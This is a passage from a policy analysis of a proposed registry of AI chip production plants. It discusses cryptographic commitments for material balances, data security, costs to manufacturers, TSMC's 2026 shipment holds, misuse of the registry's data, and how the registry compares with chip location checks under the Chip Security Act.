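*H* is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string and is practically impossible to reverse. The verifier receives only *c*. If inspectors later ask for the record, the plant reveals *m* and *r*, and the verifier repeats the calculation, which would give a different string if the record had been changed. Without the random number, the verifier could find the yield by trying all 1,001 possible values from 0.0 to 100.0 per cent.

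Another kind of commitment allows arithmetic on numbers that stay secret:

*C = gᵐ × hʳ*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and the calculation uses modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around after reaching a very large number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, and dividing gives the difference. A packaging plant could therefore commit to each figure in its material balance, and the verifier would compute:

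*C(opening stock) × C(received) ÷ [C(used or shipped) × C(scrapped) × C(closing stock)]*

If the balance is zero, the exponent of *g* is zero and only *h* raised to some power *R* remains. The plant calculates *R* by adding and subtracting the random numbers in the same way, so it can reveal *R* without revealing any production figure. The verifier then checks that the result equals *hᴿ*. The plant would also need to prove that no hidden figure is negative, and cryptographers have standard methods for this.

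Inspectors would still have to count the storeroom and have the plant open its commitment to the closing stock figure. The commitment would stop the plant from changing that figure after learning of the visit, but it would not ensure that the figure was true to begin with.

### Spies, thieves and saboteurs

A central database would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, a theft that American officials blamed on China. A new international body would probably have less money for computer security than the US government, and less experience with it.

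An intruder would gain little from the addresses, but the full declarations would show how many critical machines each plant has, where memory stocks are low, and which packaging line would stop the most production if it failed. A saboteur or military planner could use this to choose targets. Thieves would be more interested in shipping dates. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 37,000 chips that the specimen packaging plant shipped in a month would be worth about $1.1 billion.

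Changing the data might be more useful to a cheating state than stealing it. If an intruder reduced a plant's recorded output by 10,000 chips, the registry would no longer show that 10,000 were missing. Commitments would help if the plant and several governments kept copies, because the altered record would not match them.

The verifier's instruments could also bring malware into a fab, for example through a wafer counter connected to a lithography machine. In August 2018, a computer virus that arrived with the software for a new machine stopped production at several TSMC fabs. The counter should therefore have either its own sensor, with no connection to the machine's controls, or a link that physically allows data to travel only out of the machine.

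The best defence against theft is probably for the verifier to store less data. Plants could keep their wafer records on site and send the verifier only monthly totals and cryptographic commitments to the records, so a thief would need to break into many plants instead of one office. A plant could still destroy its records before an inspection, but the commitments would prove that the records had existed.

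### The burden on manufacturers

There seems to be no public estimate of what a production registry would cost. If each plant had ten people working full-time on the registry, at an assumed $200,000 each per year, it would spend $2 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of an advanced fab, which can exceed $30 billion.

A holding period that gave inspectors time to visit before chips shipped might cost more. The example plant makes 38,000 chips a month, so a three-day wait would keep about 3,800 chips, worth $114 million, in the storeroom at any time. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, holding that stock would cost the plant about $9 million a year, or $20 per chip. Buyers of a $30,000 chip would hardly notice the price increase, though they might object to the delay during a product launch.

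In its comments on the American foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) worries more about ordinary chips that the rule covers by accident. Its members, who account for more than 99 per cent of US chip industry revenue, naturally prefer lighter rules, but several of its objections would also apply to a registry.

One concerns multi-project wafers, on which several designers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design typically gets a few hundred dies. The association wants to exempt these wafers or, failing that, to allow each end user up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per batch. A registry would also need an annual limit, since nine batches of 600 dies could supply a 5,000-chip data centre if each chip used one die. A die as large as the H200's fills nearly all the area that a lithography machine prints at once, so it would be hard to fit beside other designs. The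 more likely loophole is to make small dies and later join them in one package.

The association also wants an exemption for test chips that a fab makes to check its own process, sends out for packaging and then gets back. A registry should instead list these chips separately in the material balance, because a dishonest fab could otherwise label diverted dies as tests. The association also asks to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors. It suggests limiting this exemption, if necessary, to chips with neither HBM nor the ability to connect directly to other dies, and that narrower version would be safe enough for a registry to copy.

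Timing is a harder problem for the American rule than it would be for a registry. The association points out that an OSAT cannot vouch for a finished chip until it has received and packaged the die, but the foundry needs the OSAT's statement before shipping the die. A registry could accept the planned design from the foundry and let the OSAT correct it in the next monthly report.

### The shipments held in November 2026

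After BIS changed its foundry rule in November 2026, TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars and would hurt many Asian start-ups. The Vanguard USA (2026) cautioned that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that nobody had said how many shipments it involved or how long it would last.

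Other reports are broadly consistent but focus on China. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites sources who said TSMC would halt some orders on 16-nanometre and newer processes unless customers got US licences. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied. The Financial Times, as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, reported that Samsung had also suspended some deliveries. An industry insider expected the US government to approve licences for phone chips, but only after significant delays.

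The presumption that advanced chips are controlled AI chips dates from January 2025, though Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The November rule stopped some designers from using a transistor count to overcome the presumption. According to 이, mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status had used that option. Approved companies such as Nvidia kept an easier route, so the burden fell on firms with less money for lawyers.

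A production registry would need much of the same information, including the process, the designer, the packager and the performance of the finished chip. It would also have a similar purpose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says that BIS wanted to see for itself what foundries were making instead of relying only on their customers' statements. A registry that defined its scope carelessly would also cover the same phone and car chips.

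A registry would not require a licence for each sale, so a plant that filed an incomplete declaration could still ship its phone chips and correct the form later. The plant would lose this advantage if a government made a complete declaration a condition of export. The law should therefore state that an honest mistake in a declaration does not stop a shipment.

### Misuse by whoever runs the registry

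The verifier's staff would know how many of Nvidia's next chips were in production about three months before the fabs finished them. Anyone with that information could make a fortune trading stocks. The US Department of Agriculture had a similar problem in 1905, when one of its statisticians leaked cotton forecasts to speculators. The department now prepares its most market-sensitive crop reports in a locked area without outside communications. A chip registry would need comparable precautions, along with a ban on staff trading shares in the industry.

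Firms might also misuse the data. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and other memory makers pleaded guilty in the 2000s to fixing DRAM prices. Detailed monthly output figures would help such a cartel, because each member could see whether the others were keeping to an agreed production limit. This is another reason not to publish output by firm.

Governments could use the figures to claim chips for their own companies. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association said it would be "extremely concerned" if officials used the survey data to allocate supply. The US Congress has since considered a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips before Nvidia and others could sell them to China. Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign in 2025 to remove it from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs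 on Nvidia, chip sales*. A production registry would make such a law easier to enforce, because officials could see which customers' wafers each fab was processing.

International inspectors can also serve one government's interests. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Many of the inspectors were on loan from national governments. The UN created a new inspection body later that year and employed its inspectors directly.

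A chip verifier could do the same, and could record every search of its database and let plants challenge improper requests. These measures would work better against a dishonest employee than against the government of the country where the verifier keeps its computers. That government might seize the computers or secretly order staff to cooperate. Storing the detailed records at the plants would limit what it could obtain.

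### Production outside the registry

Strict duties might encourage designers to use unregistered plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument about the American rule in 2025. It warned that foreign OSATs would "backfill the business that is lost" if foreign subsidiaries of approved US packaging firms did not share their parents' status. It also asked the government to study how far foreign customers were replacing American chip technology because of export controls.

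This seems most plausible for packaging, since a designer can replace an OSAT more easily than TSMC. The November restrictions show how difficult switching is for advanced dies. The Straits Times reports that Chinese designers would mostly be limited to TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. SMIC could offer them better processes, but Asianet Newsable reports that it is already short of capacity. Over several years, the designers' orders could help SMIC pay for new fabs.

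But these designers may lose their supplier altogether, which is a much stronger reason to leave than having to file a monthly form. A registry that required only declarations would probably cause little production to move at first. Firms might move more if they expected the registry to lead to quotas.

Members could reduce the incentive further by allowing sales of AI chips on their territory only if every die, memory stack and package came from a registered plant. A company that moved its production would then lose those customers. The rule would have no effect on a government making chips for its own use, which is the case that matters most to a treaty.

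### How wide the list should be

A registry becomes more expensive as it covers more facilities. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 comments, making chips can take as many as 300 inputs and more than 50 types of equipment. Four companies supplied over 90 per cent of the highly purified silicon used for wafers, but almost every chip needs silicon, so their records would contain very little information about AI chips.

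By contrast, processes below ten nanometres accounted for only 2 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity at that time. Although the share has probably grown, registering only the fabs that use these processes would still leave out most of the industry. It would cover SMIC's seven-nanometre production, but a cheater could avoid registration by using a 14-nanometre process and accepting slower chips. A threshold of 16/14 nanometres would close that gap but also cover processes that manufacturers have used for a decade in phones, televisions and cars.

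A two-level system like the Chemical Weapons Convention's seems a reasonable compromise. Fabs with processes below ten nanometres would file full declarations if they made AI chips, while older fabs that could be converted would give only their address, process and capacity. The verifier could ask for more if a plant bought unexpected machines or photomasks. Each item added to the declarations should either block a known way of evading the registry or provide an independent record for cross-checking. The verifier should remove any item that inspectors haven't used after two or three years.

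### Comparison with other ways of tracking chips

Registering production facilities might not be worth the cost if a cheaper system could provide the same information. The main alternatives are an ownership registry and a location check, which uses the chip itself to show roughly where it is. The table compares what each system could contribute on its own.

| Problem | Production registry | Ownership registry | Location check |
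|---|---|---|---|
| A plant makes more chips than it declares | Inspections may reveal it | Gives no production total | Works only if the extra chips connect and have the feature |
| An owner does not register some chips | Supplies a total for comparison | Lists only declared chips | May find them if they connect |
| A buyer moves chips to another country | Does not follow them | Inspections may reveal it | Works while the chips are online |
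| Chips already exist when the system begins | Does not cover them | Can include them | Works only on models that support it |

Location checks are much closer to becoming law than a production registry. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the US Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

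The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the department could choose from several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable visit. The objection is sound, and it would also apply to any registry whose inspectors announced visits long in advance.

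Another permitted method is a ping, a signal that the chip sends when it connects. One version measures how long the chip takes to answer a server in a known place. A signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

*maximum distance = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. The owner might still copy the chip's secret key to another device near the server, or keep the chip offline.

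The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that pings were also the cheapest option in the act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

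Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where the chips are.

A production registry would add little against smuggling of this kind. Nvidia did not need TSMC's production figures to notice the discrepancy at Megaspeed. A government concerned only about illegal resale of Nvidia's products should probably pay for location checks and surprise inspections first.

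The registry would be more useful against undeclared production and for enforcing an international limit on the number of AI chips. An American export law does not cover chips that SMIC makes for Chinese data centres, and a plant making chips in secret could leave out the location feature. Even if a ping shows that a chip is in the wrong country, the Chip Security Act provides no way to switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. A list of plants would help officials enforce that law.
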